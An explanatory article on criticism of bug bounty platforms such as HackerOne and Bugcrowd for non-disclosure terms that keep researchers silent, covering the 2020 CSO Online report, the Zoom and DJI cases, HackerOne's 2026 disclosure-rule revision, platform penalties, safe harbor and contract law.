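# Criticism of HackerOne and other bug bounty platforms over non-disclosure terms for researchers

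## The 2020 CSO Online report and the platforms' replies

A bug bounty program pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in an organization's systems. Some organizations run their own programs, while others hire a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Synack to sign up researchers, take in their reports and handle the payments. The organization sets the terms, which commonly require researchers to keep the flaws confidential. Critics in the security field say that organizations use these terms to buy silence about unsafe products, and that the platforms profit from this. The platforms answer that confidentiality has ordinary uses and suits organizations not yet ready for more openness.

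A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a simpler standing channel, often just a web page and an email address, through which anyone may report a flaw, normally for no payment. Researchers who use one usually expect coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, guidance from a long-established center that helps researchers and vendors deal with flaws, puts the normal wait at 45 to 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on the company, which knows its customers will read about the flaw even if it ignores the report. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, argues that private reporting works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat."

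Private programs usually remove the threat. They admit only invited or accepted researchers and are confidential by default under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids researchers to share specified information. Wladimir Palant (2018), in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it*, compared the platforms to icebergs, with the public programs as the small visible part. Palant had reported flaws through both Bugcrowd and HackerOne. Researchers who build a reputation there are invited to private programs, and they generally may not discuss the flaws they find or reveal that the program exists. Palant concluded that these programs help the platforms' revenue and otherwise do harm.

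### Porup's investigation

The complaint reached a wider audience in early April 2020, when CSO Online, a trade publication for corporate security staff, published J.M. Porup's investigation *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate labor laws, critics say*. By April 3, Schneier had reposted its main passages under the heading *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*.

Porup interviewed researchers, lawyers, platform executives and Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer. Porup also read the published terms of bounty programs, obtained review copies of two international standards on handling vulnerabilities, and opened accounts on HackerOne and Bugcrowd to see whom the platforms would accept.

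CSO's central charge is that buyers want silence and that the platforms "have pivoted to sell what willing buyers want to pay for." Bounties, which range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, give researchers a reason to stay silent. Some program owners add pressure by offering safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows their rules, only to researchers who accept the NDA. A researcher who even tweeted that a company had a private program could expect to lose their platform account. Robert Graham of Errata Security told Porup that the more a program owner closes a bounty, the more it becomes marketing. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, declined an interview but had written in 2019 that he refused to agree to any terms before reporting a flaw.

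Porup learned less from the test accounts. HackerOne advertised a community of more than 600,000, but Porup held two of those accounts, one of them forgotten since 2017. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, said that 9,650 users had submitted valid reports in 2019. This weakens the company's marketing claim but has little bearing on its non-disclosure terms. On Bugcrowd, Porup immediately got into every public program, which CSO contrasted with the company's statement that it vets researchers. However, that statement was about private programs, which had a separate form asking for professional profiles, certifications and willingness to undergo a background check. Bugcrowd would not describe the vetting itself.

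CSO also reported two legal criticisms of the platforms. Leanna Katz, then a graduate student at Harvard Law School, and Veena Dubal, a law professor, said that researchers on the platforms probably count as employees under AB 5, California's 2020 law on gig work. Dubal added that federal law entitles them to a minimum wage. Rice replied that "finders are not employees," and the founders of Bugcrowd and Synack agreed. Joan Antokol, a data-protection lawyer, argued that when an unvetted researcher reaches personal data, the program owner must report a breach under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. All three platforms played down the risk, and Rice guessed that there had been "a handful" of such notifications in 2019, if any. CSO cited no ruling on either question.

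### Zoom and DJI

CSO's leading case was a flaw in the video-calling software Zoom. Zoom's Mac version installed a small web server on the user's computer. The server let Zoom bypass the confirmation that the Safari browser had begun requiring before a link opened another application. Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, found that any website could send requests to the server, so a malicious page could join a visitor to a video call, with the camera on unless the visitor had changed the settings. The server remained after the user deleted Zoom and could reinstall the application.

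Leitschuh tweeted at Zoom on March 8, 2019 and got no reply, according to the timeline in Sherwood News' *Zoom made a big mistake* (2019). On March 26 Leitschuh emailed the details, suggested a quick fix and gave notice of publication in 90 days. Zoom offered a bounty the next day. CSO reported that the offer came through Bugcrowd with an NDA attached, and Leitschuh turned it down. Richard Farley, writing for Zoom in *Response to Video-On Concern* (2019), agreed that the researcher had declined "because of non-disclosure terms" and said such terms were common industry practice for private programs. Farley did not say how long the restrictions would have lasted, but an opinion piece, ProPrivacy's *Zoom's handling of vulnerability disclosure highlights the dark side*, reported that they would have barred Leitschuh from discussing the flaws even after Zoom had patched them.

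Farley wrote that Zoom's security team responded to the emailed report within ten minutes. Tech Monitor, drawing on Leitschuh's account, reported that the company took ten days to confirm the flaw and began to discuss a fix only 18 days before the deadline. Zoom rated the problem low-risk, and Leitschuh disagreed. On June 21 Zoom said it had fixed the flaw. The fix stopped working on July 7, and Leitschuh published on July 8, 104 days after the emailed report. In CSO's simpler account, Leitschuh went public because Zoom failed to ship a patch within 90 days. That account omits the partial fix, which counts slightly in Zoom's favor.

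Zoom's conduct after publication is better evidence for the critics than anything before it. In its first response, on July 8, the company defended the server as "a legitimate solution to a poor user experience problem" and said it had decided not to change how the application worked. A day later it released a patch that removed the server. On July 10 Apple pushed out an update that deleted it from Macs whose owners had not installed the patch, and Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan (2019), conceded in *Security Update and Our Ongoing Efforts* that "we misjudged the situation." The US Federal Trade Commission later took the server more seriously than Zoom had in its risk assessment, alleging in a complaint that installing it without adequate notice or consent was an unfair practice. Zoom settled the complaint after the CSO report came out.

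The developer Matthew Garrett reasoned on the blog mjg59 that if Leitschuh had signed the NDA, Zoom's low rating of the flaw would have led to a small payment, permanent silence and no fix. Zoom's statement of July 8 makes this plausible, since the company said it had already decided against the change. The main counterargument is that an NDA binds only the person who signs it, so someone else could have found the same server and published, though nobody can say when.

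Zoom also had no public VDP at the time. Farley admitted that the website gave no clear information on how to report a flaw, and that messaging the support team triggered the private bounty process. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in its *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) that Zoom was still steering people into a program with non-disclosure terms after the affair. Zoom promised a public VDP within weeks. Its reporting page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy details*, now offers a HackerOne form, which is subject to HackerOne's terms, and an email address for anyone unwilling to use the form.

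The second, older case began in August 2017, when the Chinese drone maker DJI announced rewards of $100 to $30,000 for finding flaws (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, found that DJI had left secret keys in publicly readable source code. Finisterre also got into customers' flight logs, passports and driver's licenses, and some of the logs belonged to accounts linked to government and military domains. Finisterre sent DJI a 31-page report. By Finisterre's account, which Gizmodo summarized, DJI gave conflicting answers about whether the discovery qualified for a reward, then offered the full $30,000, then sent a contract that "did not offer researchers any sort of protection." DJI also threatened charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers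 Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). Finisterre gave up the money and published in November 2017. DJI accused Finisterre of accessing sensitive information without authorization, SecurityWeek reported.

CSO says in one line that Finisterre walked away because DJI demanded an NDA to cover up a data breach, but his own complaint was at least as much about legal exposure. DJI ran this program itself, so the case is evidence about what companies ask of researchers and tells us very little about the platforms.

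Both stories are public because Leitschuh and Finisterre refused the money and talked. A researcher who takes the bounty and keeps quiet leaves nothing for a reporter to find. CSO could therefore document the terms and what two people gave up by rejecting them, but it had no figure for how many flaws stay hidden under such agreements or how many of those go unfixed. The number might be large, or it might be small, since a company that pays to hear about a flaw presumably has some interest in fixing it. The platforms receive the reports, so they are better placed than any journalist to produce a count. HackerOne declined to answer when Porup asked for a much simpler figure, the median income of its researchers.

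### The replies

Bugcrowd had defended its policy a year before CSO's report. A member of CERT/CC had publicly asked why Bugcrowd's documentation seemed to recommend non-disclosure to customers. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, reworded the documentation and replied in a March 2019 post on the company's blog, *On disclosure, confidentiality, and norms*. Ellis wrote that "disclosure" can mean telling the company or telling the public, and that Bugcrowd favors both. He said that coordinated disclosure is the default for public programs, and that Bugcrowd tries to talk customers out of an NDA but will support one if they insist. For private programs, the default is non-disclosure. Ellis's reason was that much of this work resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its systems, and that clients for that service have always expected confidentiality.

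The comparison is fair for a hired test of an internal system, but it fits the Zoom case badly. Leitschuh found the flaw without being hired, in software on millions of people's computers, and the private program came up only once there was a flaw to keep quiet. Ellis's defaults are also more restrictive than his post makes them sound. Bugcrowd told CSO that 90% of its bounty programs were private, so non-disclosure is the default for most of them. Even coordinated disclosure sets no deadline. The two sides publish after the fix, once they have agreed on the content, so a program owner that never fixes the flaw never has to agree to publication. Leitschuh made this complaint to CSO, saying that the platforms "aren't holding companies to a 90-day disclosure deadline."

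ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard on how vendors should receive reports of flaws and tell users about them. Moussouris, who co-wrote it, told CSO that making non-disclosure a condition of reporting "fundamentally breaks the process" the standard describes, which is meant partly to get guidance to the people affected. Rice replied that the default configuration of H1 Response, HackerOne's VDP product, lets organizations comply with all of the standard's guidance.

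These statements are about different products, and both can be true. A company that runs an open VDP, publishes advisories and also keeps a private bounty may well satisfy the standard. A company that accepts reports only through a private program with a compulsory NDA would find compliance much harder to show. CSO cited PayPal as an example, countering Rice's assurance that every VDP on HackerOne permits some kind of disclosure. Neither company is obliged to follow the standard. The ISO (2018) scope statement limits it to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure," and HackerOne's own catalog of rules, in its entry *ISO/IEC 29147, Information technology*, marks it as recommended. The dispute matters mostly for what a platform may honestly advertise. Moussouris went further, calling it false advertising at best for bounty companies to claim that they help with the companion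 standard, ISO/IEC 30111, which covers how vendors fix vulnerabilities internally.

Moussouris has interests on both sides of this argument. CSO reported that Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive, would make a good deal of money from a successful HackerOne stock offering, and Moussouris pointed out that criticizing the company went against that interest. Moussouris also founded and runs Luta Security, a consultancy that advises organizations on bounty programs and VDPs and so competes with the platforms for some of the same budgets. Luta Security wrote that Zoom hired it in the summer of 2019 to assess Zoom's bounty programs, and that the work ended in June 2020. Moussouris, the most prominent critic in CSO's report, was therefore working for Zoom, the subject of its most prominent case, when the report appeared. CSO named the consultancy but did not mention the contract. These interests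 are a reason to discount the harsher remarks about motive, but they do not change what the standard requires or what PayPal's terms said, which anyone could check.

Rice also defended letting some organizations start a private bounty before they have a VDP. Setting up a VDP is "technically straightforward but politically is a harder challenge," Rice told CSO, because customers must first settle legal, regulatory and risk concerns. A private program lets them get used to researchers by working with a few. CSO countered that a bounty is harder to run, because the offer of money brings in thousands of reports, most of them bad, while a VDP brings in a small number from people who expect nothing. Laurens Van Houtven of the security firm Latacora accused HackerOne of profiting from the volume of reports, since it charges for sorting them. Rice denied the accusation.

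Moussouris largely agrees with Rice that preparing for a VDP is difficult. When the US government ordered its civilian agencies to set up VDPs, Moussouris warned that they had limited people and technology for the job and could not build the internal process while drafting the policy (Duo, *CISA issues final order on federal vulnerability disclosure but questions remain*). Rice also has a reasonable answer to the concern about floods of reports, since an invitation list keeps the volume down, but it does so whether or not the researchers on it must stay silent forever. An NDA that expired after a fix, or after a fixed period, would let a nervous organization start just as gradually, and ProPrivacy's piece on Zoom argued for roughly that.

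The federal order was consistent with the critics' position on this point. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, issued the final version that September, five months after CSO's report. According to HackerOne's summary, *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the order prohibits any attempt to restrict a reporter's ability to disclose a flaw to others. An agency may still ask reporters to wait for a limited time while it fixes the flaw, as Security Magazine (2019) explained when the draft came out. The order covers only the VDPs of federal civilian agencies, so private companies can still write their own bounty terms.

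## How platform rules decide whether a researcher may publish

On HackerOne, the program owner largely decides whether a researcher may publish. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (currently version 1.3, dated July 27, 2026) set the default rules, but a program's own policy overrides them where they conflict. Researchers have to read both before submitting anything.

Every report starts out private. The program owner examines it and closes it with a label. "Resolved" means that the owner has dealt with the flaw, while "Informative" means roughly that the owner sees nothing that needs fixing. Either the researcher or the owner can then ask to publish the report. According to HackerOne's *Disclosure* help page, they can release the whole report or only a summary and a timeline. Whether the request succeeds depends on the program's disclosure setting.

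- Default: a Resolved report becomes public within 30 days of the request unless one side objects. A report with any other label needs both sides' agreement.
- Mutual Agreement: nothing becomes public without the owner's formal approval. Program owners have to ask HackerOne for this setting.
- Disabled: no report may become public. HackerOne offers this setting only to private programs.

Version 1.3 also has a "Last Resort" clause, which lets a researcher publish if the owner has not responded to a formal request for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least once every 30 days. The program's policy can take this right away. For example, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, runs an unpaid VDP. FINRA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* asks researchers not to discuss any flaws, "even resolved items," without its express consent, and then tells them to follow HackerOne's disclosure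 guidelines. A researcher who waited 180 days for FINRA to answer would probably still have to keep quiet.

The clause has a bigger gap because the 180 days run from the formal request, which the researcher cannot make until the report is closed. An owner that accepts a report but never fixes the flaw can leave the report open. The researcher can then post a comment asking for an update and, after five business days without a reply, request mediation, according to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*. Neither step gives the researcher a right to publish.

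Private programs are stricter, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish in any form to stay out of them. Program owners can let invited researchers read one another's reports. Russchen wrote in *Hacktivity Disclosure for Private Programs* that during HackerOne's trial of this feature, one shared report led other researchers in the same program to two previously unknown flaws. This is limited evidence that secrecy among researchers also harms the owner.

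### The July 2026 revision

The previous rules gave researchers more freedom to publish. Version 1.2 of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, dated July 29, 2019, let a researcher publish once 180 days had passed with the owner "unable or unwilling to provide a vulnerability disclosure timeline." This included owners that refused to name a date. Under version 1.3, a refusal permanently blocks publication, though an owner's failure to respond can still allow it.

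This gives owners an odd incentive to refuse researchers rather than ignore them. An owner may lose control of a report after ignoring the researcher for six months, but can keep it indefinitely by sending a one-word refusal. Because refusing is easy, the clause will mostly affect owners who have stopped reading their messages.

Researchers probably lost less in practice than the two texts suggest. Version 1.2 also let a program's policy prevail, so any owner could already opt out of the 180-day rule. HackerOne's other pages were also stricter than version 1.2. *The Disclosure Gap*, a May 2026 comparison of five platforms by the pseudonymous researcher binreaper, quotes an FAQ in which HackerOne told researchers not to publish Informative reports without checking with the program. binreaper took this to mean that the 180-day rule might not cover reports the owner had dismissed, although version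 1.2 made no such exception. The revision resolved this contradiction largely in the owners' favor.

Two smaller edits have a similar effect. If a fix takes longer than 30 days, version 1.2 said the report "may" remain private, while version 1.3 says it "must," with no upper limit. Version 1.2 also told researchers who wanted to publish that, instead of joining a private program, they could report directly to the company, possibly without safe harbor, or use HackerOne's disclosure assistance. Version 1.3 drops both options and keeps only the advice not to join a private program.

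### A worked example

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on January 1, 2027. The owner closes the report as Informative on February 1, and the researcher asks to publish the same day. The program's policy adds nothing to the platform's rules. The table gives the earliest date the flaw could become public.

| Rule | Owner refuses | Owner never replies |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, Default | Never | Unclear: July 31 or never |
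| HackerOne, Mutual Agreement | Never | July 31 |
| HackerOne, Disabled | Never | Never |
| CERT/CC, 45 days from report | February 15 | February 15 |
| 90 days from report | April 1 | April 1 |

The unclear entry comes from the drafting of version 1.3. Under the Default setting, an Informative report requires mutual agreement, so it does not become public automatically. The Last Resort clause is worded generally, but only the rules for the Mutual Agreement setting refer to it. The natural reading is that reports requiring mutual agreement are treated the same under either setting, which would give a date of July 31. However, according to the HackerOne guide, which was already online in June 2026, program approval is "always required before anything becomes public," including for Informative reports. The same guide describes the automatic release of Resolved reports, so "always" cannot be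 quite right. A researcher who relied on the natural reading would still risk their account.

Even the July 31 date under Mutual Agreement is not certain. To keep it, the researcher would have to follow up by about March 3, April 2, May 2, June 1 and July 1. HackerOne also does not define what counts as a response. If the owner writes in June that it is still considering the request, it has arguably responded, and the researcher may have to start counting again.

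The label makes a large difference, because the report would have become public by March 3 if the owner had closed it as Resolved under the Default setting and then gone silent. Critics' best argument about these rules is that the owner chooses the label, and so can decide that a report describes nothing worth fixing and still forbid its publication. Publishing the report would do little harm if the owner is right, while users have reason to want to know about the problem if the owner is wrong. A report may contain internal details that the owner has good reason to protect, but the limited version exists for such cases.

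Version 1.2 would have let the researcher publish after a refusal to give a timeline, but it did not say when the 180 days began. They would have ended on June 30 if counted from the report, or July 31 if counted from the request.

Independent disclosure deadlines apply regardless of how the owner labels or answers the report. binreaper quotes CERT/CC's policy of publishing 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, which here means April 1. If the vendor patches the flaw within that deadline, Project Zero publishes details 30 days after the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline falls to seven days. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, which here means May 1, and says it will never keep an acquired flaw quiet just because the vendor does not want to deal with it. These deadlines help only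 a researcher who has not already accepted a program's terms. Someone who sends the report through HackerOne gives up the April 1 date.

### Other platforms

Bugcrowd has no counterpart to the Last Resort clause. Even under its coordinated model, a researcher needs explicit permission to publish each submission, including those the owner has rejected. Non-disclosure is the default for on-demand bounties and penetration tests, and for any program whose terms are missing or ambiguous. On Bugcrowd, the researcher in the example would have no publication date, whether the owner refused the request or ignored it.

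The European platforms appear at least as strict, judging by the terms binreaper quoted as of March 2026. Intigriti requires written approval from both the company and Intigriti, with no time limit on either. YesWeHack's general conditions, dated February 2025, forbid users to pass information to third parties "for any reason whatsoever," and binreaper found no procedure for requesting an exception. At Zerocopter, a Dutch platform, the duty of confidentiality lapses five years after the agreement ends. Of the five platforms compared, only HackerOne offers a way to publish within a year without the owner's consent, even after the July revision.

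A platform can set a firm deadline for disclosure. Federacy's *What is a Disclosure Policy?* describes a default for new programs under which researchers may publish once the flaw is fixed and the program agrees, or 90 days after submission, whichever comes first. Federacy is much smaller than HackerOne or Bugcrowd, so its example does not show that large corporate clients would accept the same terms. Some program owners are more open than their platform requires. GitLab, a software company with a program on HackerOne, tells its staff in its *HackerOne Process* to disclose issues after releasing patches, with a 90-day waiting period.

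### The case for confidentiality

The browser company Netscape launched the first program called a "bug bounty" in 1995, with a budget of $50,000, and required that the flaws it paid for stay unpublished. According to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022), researchers had been posting Netscape's flaws to a public mailing list, which had brought the company bad press.

Owners today have better reasons than embarrassment to restrict publication. The most obvious is that they need time to fix a flaw, since attackers can exploit one that is published before a patch exists. Even after a patch is released, people who haven't installed it remain exposed. A company can repair its own website for everyone at once, but software on phones, cars or factory equipment may stay vulnerable for months after the fix comes out. Some owners also want to control who tests their systems. Palant,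 who dislikes private programs, reported that one company used its program simply to manage communication with a few chosen researchers, and that many clients expect selected testers to send better reports than the general public.

In his 2019 defense of Bugcrowd's policy, Casey Ellis agreed with the critics that publishing flaws does "lots of good" for other researchers, customers and the security community. He added that the idea can alarm companies that lack context, and Bugcrowd leaves the final choice to companies.

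Bugcrowd's later explainer, *Vulnerability Disclosure*, does not fit easily with this. It discourages both non-disclosure and publication before a fix, because non-disclosure deprives the researcher of recognition and early publication deprives the owner of the chance to fix the flaw. The explainer leaves out the product's users, who are at risk if a flaw stays both secret and unfixed.

Most of the owners' reasons support delaying publication much more than forbidding it permanently. Project Zero already allows for slow updates by waiting an extra 30 days after a patch. Permanent confidentiality is easier to defend for a system that only its owner uses, because outsiders have no patch to install and little to learn about their own exposure. It also protects trade secrets and limits bad press, two motives that CERT/CC's guide to disclosure attributes to vendors. Bad press harms the company,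 but it also pushes companies to fix vulnerabilities.

Governments have moved toward the critics' position. On July 15, 2026, twelve days before HackerOne's revision, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published joint guidance for software makers and online services. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises them to avoid blanket restrictions such as NDAs and to set time frames for both fixing and disclosing flaws. It also warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw independently. The agencies recommend outside bounty programs but urge companies to check that a program's rules do not use an NDA to prohibit coordinated disclosure. For software built for governments, they recommend non-public disclosure instead. The guidance is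 not binding, and HackerOne's Mutual Agreement setting could probably satisfy much of it if program owners usually agreed to disclosure.

### What happens in practice

It is hard to establish whether owners usually agree to publication. Bugcrowd's figure of 90% private programs, from the CSO report, is a share of programs and doesn't show how many reports each received.

Johannes Wachs collected every publicly listed report on HackerOne from January 2014 to November 2021, a total of 124,172 reports from 14,371 researchers to 502 organizations. Only 10,966 of them, about 9%, had been disclosed. For the rest, the public could see that a report existed but could not read it. HackerOne had said in 2019 that publicly listed reports made up around 20% of all those it handled, so perhaps 2% of the total had been disclosed.

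Wachs also tested whether organizations disclose more when they are new to the platform. The main model used about 96,000 reports from before 2021 and compared reports to the same organization, controlling for the year and the researcher. The first tenth of reports an organization received were 2.2 percentage points more likely to become public than its later ones, a sizable difference given an overall rate of 9%. Wachs argues that new organizations publish reports to show researchers that they are good to work with, and become more selective once they have a reputation. This fits the data, but early reports may also differ in kind from later ones because the first researchers to arrive find the easy flaws.

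These numbers do not measure suppression, because they do not show how often a researcher asked to publish and the owner refused. A low disclosure rate could mean that owners block every request, or that many researchers take the money and never ask. HackerOne could distinguish between these explanations by publishing counts of requests, refusals and unanswered requests for each setting.

Evidence from researchers suggests that many of them do not see limits on disclosure as a major problem. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Only two of the 56 mentioned limits on disclosure as a challenge. In the ratings, these limits ranked 14th of 16 challenges, while slow or missing replies from program managers ranked first.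 The statistical model implies that a participant would rate poor responsiveness as a bigger problem than disclosure limits about three times in four. Whether a program allowed disclosure ranked 12th of 15 considerations in choosing where to work.

The same people valued other researchers' disclosures highly. Being able to read disclosed reports came third of 13 platform features, just behind easy payment and easy reporting, and 18 of the 24 interviewees described learning from such reports. Invitations to private programs came fourth, so bug hunters want many public reports but also want access to programs that don't add to them. Each hunter can reasonably accept an NDA for the money, even though all of them would be better off if fewer programs required one. Wachs similarly expects companies to disclose too little, because they bear the burden of disclosure while most of the benefit goes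 to others.

Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the 159 participants by contacting people who had a public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020. This biased the survey towards researchers who had already managed to publish something, and those who refuse to join because of the NDAs, as Tavis Ormandy does, were unlikely to be included. The low ranking is good evidence that non-disclosure terms do not much bother the platforms' active workforce, but it is weak evidence against the critics because their main concern is the people using the unfixed product, who were not surveyed.

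## What enforces a researcher's silence

A researcher who publishes a flaw without permission can lose the bounty and their platform account. They may also lose the program owner's promise not to take legal action, and the owner may be able to sue them for breach of contract. Losing the account is the most likely outcome, because the platform can close it without going to court.

### Payment and platform access

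Under HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, a researcher who publishes without authorization gets a final warning for the first offense and a permanent ban for the second. They can also forfeit the reward. HackerOne describes these penalties as a minimum, although it reserves the right to reduce or increase them. The rule covers social media posts and conversations, and it applies even if the owner has dismissed the report or already fixed the flaw.

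Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* assign researchers two penalty points for revealing that a private program exists, three for threatening to publish a flaw and four for publishing it. Four points bring a temporary suspension and five a ban, which the researcher can ask Bugcrowd to review after a year. One- and two-point offenses normally lapse after 12 months, but a four-point offense never does. A researcher who once published without permission could therefore be banned years later for a one-point offense, such as contacting a customer outside the platform.

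| Conduct | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing without permission | Final warning, then permanent ban | 4 points (temporary suspension) |
| Harassment | Final warning, then 12-month ban, then permanent ban | 4 points (temporary suspension) |
| Testing that disrupts the owner's systems | Educational message, three warnings, 12-month ban, then permanent ban | 1 point (coaching message) |

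Both platforms punish unauthorized publication much more heavily than disruption of a customer's systems, and HackerOne bans researchers sooner for repeated unauthorized publication than for repeated harassment. One reason might be that publishing a flaw, unlike causing an outage, can't be undone. However, the listed penalties are the same whether or not publication could still help an attacker.

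HackerOne's code also restricts even write-ups that the owner has approved, which should not "damage a program's reputation." Taken literally, this could rule out an accurate account of an owner that ignored a serious flaw for a year. The code also makes it unclear whether researchers can safely use the Last Resort clause, which lets some of them publish after 180 days without a reply. HackerOne requires anyone using the clause to follow the code, which requires the owner's explicit approval before any details become public. HackerOne presumably doesn't intend to punish people for using its own clause, but a cautious researcher would ask its support team first. The code exempts legally protected disclosures to specific agencies.

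Bugcrowd's rules also conflict on where to report out-of-scope flaws. Under its *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a researcher who wants to keep the right to publish such a flaw should report it directly to the owner. But in its behavior standards, Bugcrowd asks researchers to submit serious out-of-scope flaws through the platform, and those who do could lose that right.

These penalties matter more to researchers who depend on the platform. A ban would do little harm to a salaried engineer like Jonathan Leitschuh. Someone who lives on bounties would lose access to every program on the platform, including private ones they had earned through their reputation. A ban would not free them to publish, either. binreaper quoted a December 2024 version of HackerOne's code under which the duty of confidentiality continues after the relationship ends. Bugcrowd keeps its enforcement decisions private, so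 outsiders can't easily tell how often it bans researchers for publishing.

### Safe harbor

Finding a flaw may involve conduct that anti-hacking law covers, although publishing it is not hacking. If the system owner's safe harbor applies only to researchers who follow all of the owner's rules, including the NDA, one who breaks the NDA by publishing risks a legal claim over the earlier testing.

A researcher's legal risk depends on what they tested. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) associates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly with accessing other people's devices without permission. Kevin Finisterre, who accessed DJI's customer records, had good reason to want a firm promise of legal protection. Leitschuh probably had less to fear because he studied an application that people could install on their own Macs, though copyright law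 and license terms can still create risks for such research.

CSO's main example was PayPal. On its website in spring 2020, PayPal told anyone who found a flaw to open a HackerOne account and accept the terms of its bounty program. Fortune (2020) reported that CyberNews, a publication, said it had trouble getting a response when it tried to report flaws directly to PayPal. PayPal referred CyberNews to the HackerOne program, where it submitted its findings two months after its first attempt.

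PayPal's terms prohibited researchers from disclosing their findings to any third party without "prior written approval." PayPal promised not to sue or refer the matter for public inquiry if it concluded "in our sole discretion" that the researcher had followed all of its terms. It refused safe harbor to anyone who reported a flaw another way, so researchers who wanted to remain free to publish had to go without that protection.

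CSO called PayPal's program private, apparently by mistake. In September 2019, Duran wrote on behalf of PayPal's bounty team in *PayPal Celebrates Its First Anniversary on HackerOne* that the company had first invited its existing researchers and then opened the program to the public. If so, a public program had the kind of NDA that researchers would expect only in a private one.

HackerOne's Alex Rice said that every VDP on the platform permits some kind of disclosure. This was true of PayPal only in the narrow sense that PayPal could approve a researcher's request to publish, and almost any NDA permits disclosure in that sense. PayPal (2020) said that it worked closely with researchers on disclosure and based its decisions on the possible harm to customers, partners and others rather than on the severity of the flaw. Sometimes another vendor wanted to release a patch first. These are reasonable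 grounds for delay, but PayPal did not say how many requests it approved.

PayPal kept both clauses after the criticism. They appear in a later version of its terms, copied by the policy index FireBounty. That version mentions Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, so it dates from then or later. It also lets PayPal remove a researcher whose participation might harm its reputation, and it requires researchers to cover PayPal's costs if a third party brings a claim over their submission.

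Braintree, a payments service owned by PayPal, has a more permissive policy for one of its software libraries. In its *Security Policy* as of May 2026, Braintree accepted reports by email as well as through HackerOne and asked researchers not to publish before a fix. The policy also incorporated PayPal's HackerOne policy, so it is unclear whether a researcher could publish after the fix without approval.

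Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told CSO that many bounty programs use "sole discretion" clauses, which limit how much a safe harbor can reassure researchers. Park and Albert add that a court may require the company to interpret its terms in good faith. PayPal might then be unable to withdraw its protection arbitrarily, but a researcher would probably have to be in a lawsuit already to benefit.

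Companies can make firmer promises. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* treat research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the main US anti-hacking and copyright-circumvention laws. A judge could check a researcher's compliance without relying on GitHub's opinion.

Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, surveyed the terms of dozens of bounty programs in 2017 and found that vague promises were common. Elazari wrote for Tripwire that programs often required researchers to obey all applicable laws without granting the access authorization that would make their testing lawful.

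HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, gives program owners a standard promise to adopt in place of their own wording. HackerOne has since added a separate version for AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Standard wording helps with the problem Elazari described because researchers have fewer conflicting texts to interpret. However, it does not give them a right to publish, because HackerOne's code of conduct requires the owner's approval even in programs that have adopted the standard.

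Rice told CSO that HackerOne discourages customers from withholding safe harbor in this way, and will remove any that take "unreasonable punitive action against finders," such as making legal threats. He pointed to Voatz, an online voting company that HackerOne had removed that week. It was the first customer HackerOne had ever removed, about eight years after the platform's launch. The lack of earlier removals might mean that customers rarely threatened researchers, or that HackerOne rarely acted when they did. Removal doesn't stop a customer from suing or release researchers from an NDA.

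In version 1.2 of its disclosure guidelines, HackerOne told program owners not to threaten researchers with legal action or refer them to law enforcement without good reason. It also told researchers that the more closely they followed the guidelines, the better it could protect them in a dispute. Version 1.3, from July 2026, contains neither passage. HackerOne may still hold customers to the same standard by contract, but researchers can no longer point to it in the guidelines.

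### Breach of contract

Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer and co-author of the guide with Sunoo Park, argued in an August 2025 USENIX Security talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, that bounty platforms have undermined the bargain behind coordinated disclosure. Companies direct reports to a platform, and researchers can submit them only by accepting confidentiality terms that may never expire. Albert said that some of these restrictions are unenforceable under contract law, and called on platforms and companies to ban agreements that require non-disclosure. Schneier endorsed the talk.

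Under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), researchers accept a program's policy by submitting a report. This forms a contract between the researcher and the program owner, and HackerOne says it has no part in it. Researchers accept a separate duty of confidentiality under HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), which define confidential information to include the content of reports.

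Park and Albert set out the general rules of US contract law, which vary somewhat by state. Courts usually enforce NDAs. They are less willing to enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms, such as those on websites, because people enter NDAs more deliberately and can at least in principle negotiate them. Website terms generally do not bind someone who had no meaningful notice of them, though lack of notice is harder to argue after opening an account. New terms generally do not bind people the company has not told about the change. Breach of contract is a civil matter, in which a court can award damages or order someone to stop the breach.

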